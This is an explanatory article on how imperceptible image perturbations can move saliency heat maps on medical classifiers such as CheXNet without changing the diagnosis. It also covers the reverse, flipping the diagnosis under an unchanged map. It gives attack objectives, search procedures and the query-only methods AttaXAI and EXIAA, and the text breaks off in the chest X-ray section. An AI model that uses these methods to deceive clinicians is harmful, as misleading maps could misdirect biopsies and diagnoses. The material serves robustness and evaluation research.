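# Misleading explanations in medical imaging: how small image changes can move a heat map away from the disease

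## What does a heat map on a medical image show?

Software that classifies medical images takes in a scan and returns a number, usually the probability that the patient has a given disease. Many of these programs also display a heat map, a colour overlay that marks the regions of the scan that contributed most to that number. Researchers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. The colours represent importance scores, one per pixel, which a separate procedure called the explanation method computes from the trained classifier and the scan. The map is a post-hoc explanation because the method runs after training and does not change the classifier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, describes such maps as the most widely used kind of explanation in their field.

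The classifier and the explanation method are different computations, so a deliberately chosen change to the scan, too faint to see, can move the heat map while the diagnosis stays the same. Knowing what the heat map's scores represent helps explain how this happens, and that differs a good deal from method to method.

### One radiograph, from pixels to overlay

CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier from Stanford University, is old for the field, but the process that turns an X-ray into a heat map is short enough to follow. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained and tested it on a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted labels for up to 14 conditions per image, including pneumonia, from the written radiology reports. The training labels did not mark where in the image the disease was.

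The software first shrinks a new radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels. A chest film is roughly 40 cm across, so each pixel now covers nearly 2 mm, and a 1 cm nodule is five or six pixels wide. The 50,176 brightness values then pass through a network of 121 layers. Most of these are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and measure how well each patch matches each filter. Later layers apply their filters to the output of earlier ones. The result is 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 7 × 7 cells. A high value in a cell means that the network detected that map's pattern in that part of the chest.

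The network averages each feature map to a single number, multiplies it by a learned weight for pneumonia, and adds up the results to get a score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The version for all 14 diseases has a set of weights for each disease and returns 14 probabilities.

For the overlay, Rajpurkar and colleagues used class activation mapping (CAM), which leaves out the averaging:

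M = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight for the disease. M is again a 7 × 7 grid, which the program stretches to the size of the radiograph and lays over it in colour. In a network of this design, the average of the 49 cells equals the score, up to a constant, so the map shows how much each place contributes to the score. The map is coarse, because each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide, close to 6 cm of chest. It looks smooth on the screen only because the program has stretched it.

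The map M does not distinguish disease from anything else that raises the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes classifiers for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. A CAM overlay for such a network could highlight the drain, which would correctly show what the network used.

Accuracy figures do not reveal this. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly picked patient with the disease than to a randomly picked patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.937 for emphysema. Because the calculation uses only the scores and the true labels, a classifier that relies on drains can have a very high AUC as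 long as the drains are there.

### Slopes, and sums of slopes

CAM works only for networks that end in averaging followed by one layer of weights. Most other methods start from the gradient, which is available for almost any neural network. Write S(x) for the score of one disease on the image x, and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The plain gradient map, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), is

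gᵢ = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

The value at pixel i shows how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Many displays show only the size of this value, not its sign. The map therefore marks where a small edit would change the score, which is not necessarily where the disease is.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example of how the gradient can differ from an input's contribution to the output. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the output of 1 is due entirely to x, but the gradient is 0. Similarly, a gradient map could miss an opacity so obvious that the model's score has levelled off.

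Input times gradient multiplies pixel i's brightness, xᵢ, by its slope, ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, this product would be exactly what pixel i contributed. For a deep network, which is not a weighted sum, the products generally do not add up to the score. The maps also tend to look grainy because a deep network's slopes vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around the flat stretches. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, fades it up to the real image, and accumulates the slopes along the way:

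IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all the pixels then add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, x now gets the full score of 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral.

Each pixel's number is its share of the difference between this image and the baseline, so it depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, shows this with the function x₁x₂ where both inputs equal 1. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½. Measured from (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because each is a comparison with a different baseline. On radiographs, a black pixel is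 identical to the black baseline, so it scores zero however much the network relied on it. This affects heat maps for pneumothorax, which is air and therefore looks black on an X-ray.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with the graininess instead. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The usual noise level is 10–20% of the image's brightness range, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The result is the average slope around the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of another function, the network blurred by the noise. The cleaner picture therefore describes a slightly different model from the one that made the diagnosis. A common variant averages the sizes of the slopes without their signs,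 and its result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended CAM to networks without the special ending. Where CAM has a learned weight for each feature map, Grad-CAM has the average gradient over that map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ (summed over the cells)

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it to keep only the features that raise the score. Negative cells probably belong to some other class, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. The networks they mainly used produced a 14 × 14 grid. On a network built like CheXNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same picture as CAM.

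On other networks it may not, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Suppose a single feature map has two cells, both with the value 4, and the next layer multiplies the left cell by +3 and the right cell by −1. The left cell adds 12 to the score and the right cell subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 1 and marks both cells as equally hot. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding the feature maps together, which here gives 12 and −4. They proved that for networks ending in one fully connected layer (a layer with a separate weight for every cell), their version highlights only places that raised the score. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder than the corrected ones.

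A Grad-CAM value measures how strongly a cell contains features that raise the score on average across the image. The value is also relative, because standard practice is to rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it. The hottest spot is therefore fully red on every scan, and a red patch on a film with a 3% probability of pneumonia can look just like one on a film with 97%.

### Relevance propagation

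Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out. It begins at the output with the whole score and works backwards one layer at a time, and at every neuron it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ the weight of its connection to neuron j, and zⱼ everything that arrives at j. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays constant from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb, and researchers call this conservation. Since zⱼ can come close to zero, a tiny constant ε goes into the denominator, which gives the formula its name, the ε-rule. (It has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε below.)

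A pixel's relevance is its share of the score under the chosen rule, and LRP has several rules. Sarpong and Commey note that one of them, the ε-rule, reduces to input times gradient on a ReLU network without constant terms. Sources disagree about whether LRP's scores depend only on what the network computes or also on how it was built. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP assigned them different scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats their conclusion. Sarpong and Commey, however, list LRP as giving such networks the same scores under its standard rules on certain families of network. The counterexample is the stronger evidence, at least against any claim that LRP always does this.

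Many newer classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into square patches and let the numbers for each patch draw on those of the others through a mechanism called attention. The attention weights themselves depend on the image, so the network multiplies two image-dependent quantities together, and the ε-rule alone has no answer for how to split the credit. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing operations:

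- For a product of two quantities, each factor gets half the relevance.
- For normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, the relevance passes through unchanged.
- For softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, they use a linear approximation: input i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is its softmax weight and the R's on the right are the relevances arriving from above. A constant term absorbs the rest.

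Researchers compared heat map methods by replacing parts of the image with a neutral value, once starting from the parts the map marked as most relevant and once from the least relevant. They plotted the model's confidence for each order and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better map. On a vision transformer that classifies everyday photographs, AttnLRP scored 6.19, Integrated Gradients 1.54, input times gradient 0.80, and an adaptation of Grad-CAM 0.27. SmoothGrad scored −0.04, no better than random relevance scores, which got 0.01.

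Most of this large gap comes from the γ-rule, a noise-reducing LRP rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, rather than from the new attention rules. An earlier form of LRP for transformers scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues gave it the γ-rule, which AttnLRP also uses on images. *Revisiting LRP* objects that LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding, the numbers that record where each patch sits in the image, and so break conservation.

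### Covering things up

Two other methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, slides a patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. LIME repeatedly hides different combinations of irregular image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, using the model's coefficients as the map. Both methods measure real changes in the output, but on images with parts missing, which may be unlike any in the network's training data.

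### Plausible and faithful

Clinicians use the overlay to locate a finding, as when a warm patch on a chest CT points to the nodule that the software has detected. They also use it to decide whether to accept the finding. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises immediate suspicion when the answer is correct but the heat is on the wrong part of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and expected specialists to use the maps to build trust in the grades and settle borderline cases. In their example, the scores clustered on a few visible lesions, positive around the rims and negative inside, which suggests that the network responded to the lesions' borders.

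Both uses depend on the review's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. A map is plausible if it highlights what a clinician expects, and faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. A clinician can judge plausibility by eye, but judging faithfulness requires comparing the map with the model itself.

The overlay on the chest drain is faithful but implausible, and it is useful because it reveals that the classifier relies on the drain. A map that is plausible but unfaithful does more harm. As the review recounts, Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, progressively replaced their learned parameters with random numbers, and recomputed the heat maps. Several popular methods still produced similar maps. One was guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. The maps followed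 edges and textures in the image, which are present regardless of what the network has learned. On a radiograph with a sharply bordered mass, such a method could outline the mass even if the network had learned nothing about masses. A radiologist would find the map convincing and could not distinguish it from a faithful one by inspection alone.

Researchers have rarely checked the quality of these explanations. The review cites a count of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that used deep learning for diagnosis. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one used a formal measure of its quality.

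### How small is a small change?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's output. If x is the original image and δ is the change, with one number per pixel, the altered image is x + δ. The change may target the prediction or the explanation. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on the explanation as one where the classifier gives the same answer for both images but the explanation method gives different maps.

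"Small" needs a ruler, and two are in common use. With brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all pixels

ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation norm an experiment allows. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 means no pixel may change by more than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, a difference people usually cannot see.

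The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Shifting all 50,176 pixels of a CheXNet-sized radiograph by 2/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.008 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.76. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in both norms. The shift across all pixels is larger in ℓ2, even though only the single-pixel change is visible. An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size, and budgets in different norms can't be compared directly.

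Neither norm measures how alike two pictures look. For that, many experiments use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the pictures window by window:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

Here μ is the average brightness of each window, σ² is its variance, and σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two windows, which measures how closely their light and dark areas line up. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. The overall SSIM is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures with unrelated patterns score near 0. In an explanation attack, the SSIM between the original and altered scans should stay close to 1, while the SSIM between their heat maps should fall.

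## How can an invisible change move the heat map and leave the diagnosis alone?

In an explanation attack, the attacker looks for the faint change δ that alters the heat map most while the diagnosis stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

maximise D(h(x), h(x + δ))

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

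Here h(x) is the heat map for the image x, and D measures how far apart two heat maps are. The second condition requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so its probability may change. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each map by the sum of its values before comparing, so a map that gets brighter or dimmer by the same factor everywhere does not count as changed.

### Value and slope

The diagnosis depends on the value of the score, while a gradient map shows the score's slope. A hiker who steps over a ridge stays at almost the same height, but the uphill direction is now behind them. Similarly, even with just two pixels, a small change can shift the direction of the slope while barely changing the score.

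Suppose a network's score is max(t, c), where t is the brightness of a pixel in a tumour and c is the brightness of a pixel in the corner of the image. A small ReLU network can compute this, because max(t, c) = t + ReLU(c − t).

| | Tumour pixel t | Corner pixel c | Score | Gradient map (t, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| Altered | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0, 1) |

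In the original image, t is larger than c, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the score equals t. Brightening the tumour pixel raises the score, and brightening the corner pixel does nothing. The attacker then changes each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. Now c is larger and the score equals c. The score is still 0.50, but all the importance has moved from the tumour to the corner.

Two of the other methods have the same problem. The input times gradient map changes from (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50). Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same two maps, because the pixel that is brighter in the final image is also brighter throughout the fade from black.

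The example is simplified. It starts right next to the crease where t and c are equal, and with t = 0.90 and c = 0.10 no change of 0.01 would move the map. A deep network has a crease wherever one of its many ReLUs switches on or off, so a real image is likely to be near many of them. But crossing one crease in a deep network usually changes the map only a little, so the attacker has to find a change that crosses many of them in useful directions. The score also stays exactly the same here because the two pixels are interchangeable, whereas in a real network the attacker has to look for a change that keeps the score steady.

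Sarpong and Commey explain that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, but its gradient map is piecewise constant. When a small change to the image crosses from one piece to the next, the map changes abruptly while the score barely changes.

For a smooth score there is a limit to how far the map can move:

‖∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

Both norms are ℓ2 norms, and L is the greatest curvature of S in the region, meaning the fastest rate at which its gradient can change. If L is small, a small change to the image can only produce a small change in the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the gradient changes by 1.41 while the image changes by 0.0141, so L would have to be at least 100. If the pixels start at 0.500 and 0.499, an image change a tenth as large is enough to swap them, so L would have to be at least 1,000. No finite L works at a crease, so the inequality doesn't limit how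 much the gradient of a ReLU network can change there.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a statement about attacks that hold the score fixed. All the images with the same score as x form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along the surface, so the direction of the gradient changes only as far as the surface bends. To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, which has a rounded corner:

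softplus_β(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ β C d(x, y)

In the second line, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance between the images x and y measured along the surface. A larger β makes the corner sharper and the bound weaker. In the two-pixel example with β = 100, the tumour pixel's gradient falls from 0.73 to 0.27. With β = 1 it falls only from 0.5025 to 0.4975, so smoothing is an obvious defence. On a strongly curved surface, d can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so nearly identical images can still have very different maps. The proof covers only gradient maps, but Dombrowski and colleagues expected a similar result for methods such as LRP because their attacks worked on those too.

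### Many pixels, each changed a little

Curvature alone does not explain why such faint changes suffice. Ghorbani and colleagues pointed to the number of pixels. Take a single unit, S = g(w·x), where w holds one weight per pixel and g is a smooth nonlinear function. To first order, a change δ alters every pixel's gradient by the fraction

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

On a radiograph of 224 × 224 pixels, let each weight be +1/224 or −1/224, so that w has length 1. If the attacker moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction of its weight, w·δ is 1.76. If the pixels move by the same amount in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel and w·δ is typically about 0.008, less than 1/200 of the coordinated value. The advantage of coordination grows with the size of the image, and Ghorbani and colleagues found photographs of 32 × 32 pixels harder to attack than full-sized ones.

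A single unit is too simple to show heat moving, however. The fraction above is the same for every pixel, so the whole map scales up or down together, and dividing by the total cancels the effect. Heat can move only if the network has at least two units with different weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is

∇S = Σⱼ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight pattern of hidden unit j and vⱼ its weight in the score. The map is a mixture of these patterns. By changing the factors g′, an attacker can fade out a pattern centred on the tumour and bring up one centred somewhere else.

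A small change to the image can move the heat map without much effect on the score. Ghorbani and colleagues worked through the case where the hidden units' patterns are at right angles to one another. In that case, the change that alters the gradient fastest follows one unit's pattern, while the change that alters the score fastest mixes all of them. Keeping the score constant to first order also restricts the attacker very little, since it rules out only one direction among 50,176.

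CAM on a network like CheXNet needs a different explanation because the map is computed without gradients. The score fixes only the average of the map's 49 cells, so heat can move from one cell to another as long as the average stays the same. To move it, the attacker has to change the feature maps themselves, as an ordinary prediction attack does. Sarpong and Commey say that Ghorbani and Dombrowski attacked Grad-CAM, but neither Ghorbani's group nor Dombrowski's tested it.

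### Searching for the change

Attackers who know the network usually find δ step by step:

1. Compute the heat map of the current image, and how the attacker's goal would respond to a slight change in each pixel.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that helps.
3. Pull back any pixel that has gone over the budget.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep the best image that still has the original label.

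The first step is difficult in a ReLU network. A gradient map consists of slopes, so its response to a pixel is a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in such a network. In the two-pixel example, the map stays at (1, 0) right up to the tie, so the second derivative doesn't show which way to change the pixels. Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups therefore both ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then tested the finished image on the original network.

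The simplest goal is to reduce the share of total importance held by the k pixels that were hottest in the original map. Ghorbani and colleagues tried this, and also tried moving the map's centre of mass as far as possible and drawing heat into a region they chose. In one example, they shifted the heat from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

They tested the first two goals on 512 everyday photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. Each attack ran for 300 steps of half a grey level. Every label stayed the same, and the model's confidence hardly changed.

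One measure of an attack's success was how many of the 1,000 hottest pixels, about 2% of the image, were still among the hottest 1,000 afterwards. Random noise of eight grey levels brought this below 30% on average, and the attacks brought it much lower. The drop from noise is partly due to a weakness in the measure, since neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without any visible effect. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The distance that a map's centre of mass moved agreed better with what people could see, and by that measure the attacks were clearly different from noise.

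### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, which was to reproduce a whole heat map of the attacker's choosing. They minimised

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where hᵗ is the target map, g(x) is the network's full list of outputs, and γ sets how much weight the outputs get. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second holds all the outputs in place, which is stricter than preserving the label. The formula is looser about the image, since it has no perturbation budget. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original and altered images afterwards instead, using SSIM and two other measures as well as their own eyes.

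In one experiment, researchers altered 100 everyday photographs for each of six explanation methods, trying to make each photograph's heat map match that of another, chosen at random. The methods were the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns. The altered maps closely resembled their targets. A picture of a dog acquired the heat map of a cat, and in another example the map spelled out a sentence that said it had been manipulated. The network still gave every image its original label, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

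The main experiments used VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on three other designs, including DenseNet-121, which CheXNet is built on. Those networks classified everyday photographs, so the result shows that the design alone offers no protection, but experiments on clinical images are needed to show whether medical models are also vulnerable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that later researchers got similar effects with sparse changes, which alter relatively few pixels.

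### Flipping the diagnosis under an unchanged map

An attack can also do the reverse, changing the prediction while keeping the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes this from attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction. An ordinary prediction attack often disturbs the heat map too, which a user might notice. Keeping the map unchanged removes that warning.

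Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, added a term for the heat map to a standard prediction attack:

minimise ℓ(x + δ) + λ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

ℓ is small when the network is confident in the wrong class the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the map counts. The search went faster when it started with several hundred steps of the ordinary attack and then added the second term.

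Zhang and colleagues attacked two networks on 1,000 everyday photographs each, using four explanation methods: the plain gradient, CAM, a method that trains a second network to draw the map, and a method that searches for the smallest part of the image whose removal lowers the score. Depending on the network and method, 96% to 100% of the attacks produced the wrong class that the researchers had picked at random. To compare the maps, they divided the area that was hot in both by the area that was hot in either. This overlap averaged more than 0.5 for all four methods, and more than 0.9 for the one that trains a second network. A threshold of 0.5 is fairly generous, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share two thirds of their area. In the sample images, though, the researchers could not tell the maps apart by eye, while the ordinary attack left maps that were easily recognised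 as altered.

They attributed this to a gap between the classifier and the explanation, since a heat map describes only part of what the classifier computes. In CAM, for example, suppose the 49 cells of a CheXNet-style map average 2 and the network's constant term is −1. The score is then 1, which gives a probability of 73%. If every cell shrinks to a quarter of its value, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, but the two maps look identical after the usual rescaling.

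### What the attacker has to know

All the searches so far need white-box access, meaning access to the network's parameters and the explanation method. Anyone can get these if the model is public, and so can an insider at the company that makes it. An attacker who can also replace the model doesn't need to change the images. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) retrained networks to give false Grad-CAM maps with little loss of accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that such retraining can manipulate explanations arbitrarily.

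Without the model's parameters, an attacker can train a substitute model, compute δ on it and hope that δ also works on the real model. The direct evidence for such attacks on explanations comes from text. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022), researchers altered sentences to mislead the explanations of one model, then tested the same sentences on other models and explanation methods. The explanations still changed, but less than under a direct attack. Zhang and colleagues mentioned using a substitute model for images but left it to further work. They found that an image altered to fool one type of explanation method often failed to fool another, so an attacker with a good substitute model may still need to know which method the software uses.

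The remaining option is to work from outputs alone. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) does this with an evolutionary search called AttaXAI. The search adds random noise to the image to create a batch of variants, submits each one to the software, and records the resulting class scores and heat map. It then rates the variants with essentially Dombrowski's formula and moves the image towards the higher-rated ones. Averaging over many variants approximates the slope that a white-box attacker would calculate directly.

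Vitrack Tamam and colleagues ran AttaXAI on 100 pairs of photographs for each combination of network and explanation method. They used 50,000 queries per image, which would take about 14 hours at one query a second. Every altered image kept its label, and in the examples they published, the altered maps look like the targets.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues' numbers are less convincing. For VGG-16 on full-sized photographs, the mean squared error between the altered map and the target averaged 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the maps add up to 1, as Dombrowski's do, that corresponds to an error of about 0.00003 per pixel, which is more than the average pixel's importance of 0.00002. The formula also set no limit on how much the photograph could change. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the error in the map fell by a third, while the recorded difference between the altered photograph and the original more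 than tripled. The researchers noted that a smaller error did not always make the attack more convincing.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, dispensed with the search. Their attack uses the classifier's predictions and heat maps to build the altered image in one step:

1. Find the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability for the original image. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
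2. From a collection of images, pick one that the classifier most confidently assigns to the runner-up class.
3. Compute that image's heat map and select its highest-scoring pixel values, for example the top 10% of those with positive importance.
4. Blend these values into the same positions in the original, with a weight α for the new value and 1 − α for the old.

With α = 0.03, no pixel can change by more than 3% of the brightness range, or just under eight grey levels. The attack needs far fewer queries per image than AttaXAI, though the attacker must first run a collection of images through the classifier to find suitable ones.

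Pesce and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16). They summed the absolute change in the heat map over all pixels and divided it by the total of the original map, so the result can exceed 100%. For comparison, they also tested random noise at the same settings. The figures below are for α = 0.03 and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images.

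| Share of positive values blended in | ResNet-18, EXIAA | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, EXIAA | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18 its advantage was small, and at the least noticeable settings, 1% and 5% of the values, noise changed the maps more. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms noise at equal α, but this is not true at those settings. With plain gradient maps on ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps more than noise did even at 1%, but by less than three percentage points. The comparison also favours the attack somewhat, because its images differed more from the originals than the noisy ones did.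 At α = 0.03, the classifier's confidence changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on average.

The percentages also don't measure where the heat went. A map can change by 70% because its fine texture has shifted everywhere, while the brightest region stays over the same object. EXIAA has no target map and no way to steer heat to a chosen place, whereas AttaXAI attempts to do so. EXIAA also relies on a runner-up class, which assumes a classifier that picks one class out of many. Pesce and colleagues leave for future work how to adapt it to models like CheXNet, which can report several diseases at once.

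## On which medical images has this been demonstrated?

Most explanation attacks have targeted networks that classify everyday photographs. Researchers have also moved heat maps without changing the diagnosis on breast ultrasound, brain MRI and chest X-ray images. Most of the published numbers come from chest X-rays. Nearly all of this work dates from before 2025 and used convolutional networks, mainly ResNet and DenseNet, so it shows how the models of that time behaved.

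### Tumours

In *Explainable AI and susceptibility to adversarial attacks*, Rasaee and Rivaz (2021) attacked a network that classifies breast ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Location matters in this case because doctors could use the heat map to choose where to take a biopsy.

da Silva, Arrais and colleagues (2023), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images*, a survey of 32 studies, describe the set-up. One of the two image collections is public and has 780 images from 600 women aged 25 to 75, sorted into normal, benign and malignant. The other has only 250 images, which is few for training a network, so the researchers added modified copies. They scaled the images to 224 × 224 pixels. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that they had changed so that it learned more than one task at once, and Grad-CAM drew the heat maps.

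To alter the images they used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The standard form of this attack is designed to change the prediction, so any movement of the heat map is a side effect.

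Rasaee and Rivaz report that practically undetectable changes to an image altered the heat map dramatically, sometimes changing the classification too and sometimes not. Whether the classification changes depends on how confident the network was to begin with. For example, if a change lowered the malignancy score by 1.5, a tumour that started at 3.0 (a probability of 95%) would fall to 82% and still be classified as malignant, while one that started at 1.0 (73%) would fall to 38% and be classified as benign.

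It is much less clear how far the maps moved. In their abstract, Rasaee and Rivaz don't give a distance or overlap score for the maps, or say in how many images the heat moved but the label stayed the same. Da Silva and colleagues don't give these figures either, and they wanted more detail about the training and experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that such cases exist on breast ultrasound, but not of how common they are.

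It would not be hard to measure how often an explanation attack moves the heat off the tumour. Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, scored heat maps on 780 breast ultrasound images, apparently the same public collection, against lesion outlines drawn by experts. One of their measures, the pointing game, checks whether the hottest pixel lies inside the outline. Another is the share of the lesion that the hot region covers. Researchers could compute both before and after an attack.

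The second result on tumours is for brain MRI, and comes from *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024). (Its first author, Jiajin Zhang, is not the Xinyang Zhang of *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.) They worked mainly on chest X-rays, but repeated their experiments on 7,022 brain images with a ResNet-50 trained to classify tumours. In one experiment they moved the heat map towards a pattern they had chosen while holding the prediction steady, and in another they changed the prediction while holding the map steady.

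For both, the article says only that the researchers reached "similar conclusions" to those for chest X-rays, and it gives the figures only in the supplement. It does not say how often the original heat map lay on the tumour. If the map started elsewhere, the attack moved it, but not off the tumour.

Very few studies have moved a heat map off a tumour while the diagnosis stayed the same. These two seem to be the only ones from before 2025, and neither article's main text states how often this happened. A 2026 comparison of explanation methods included explanation attacks on three medical datasets.

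### A square in the corner of a chest X-ray

The chest X-ray experiments are far better documented. *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2022) described an early version at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. The 2024 article added more experiments, a mathematical analysis and a test with radiologists.

Zhang and colleagues used the 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert, a public collection of 223,648 chest radiographs from 64,740 patients. They trained and tuned their networks on 191,027 of these and tested them on the other 202, although in the abstract they describe the evaluation as covering all 191,229.

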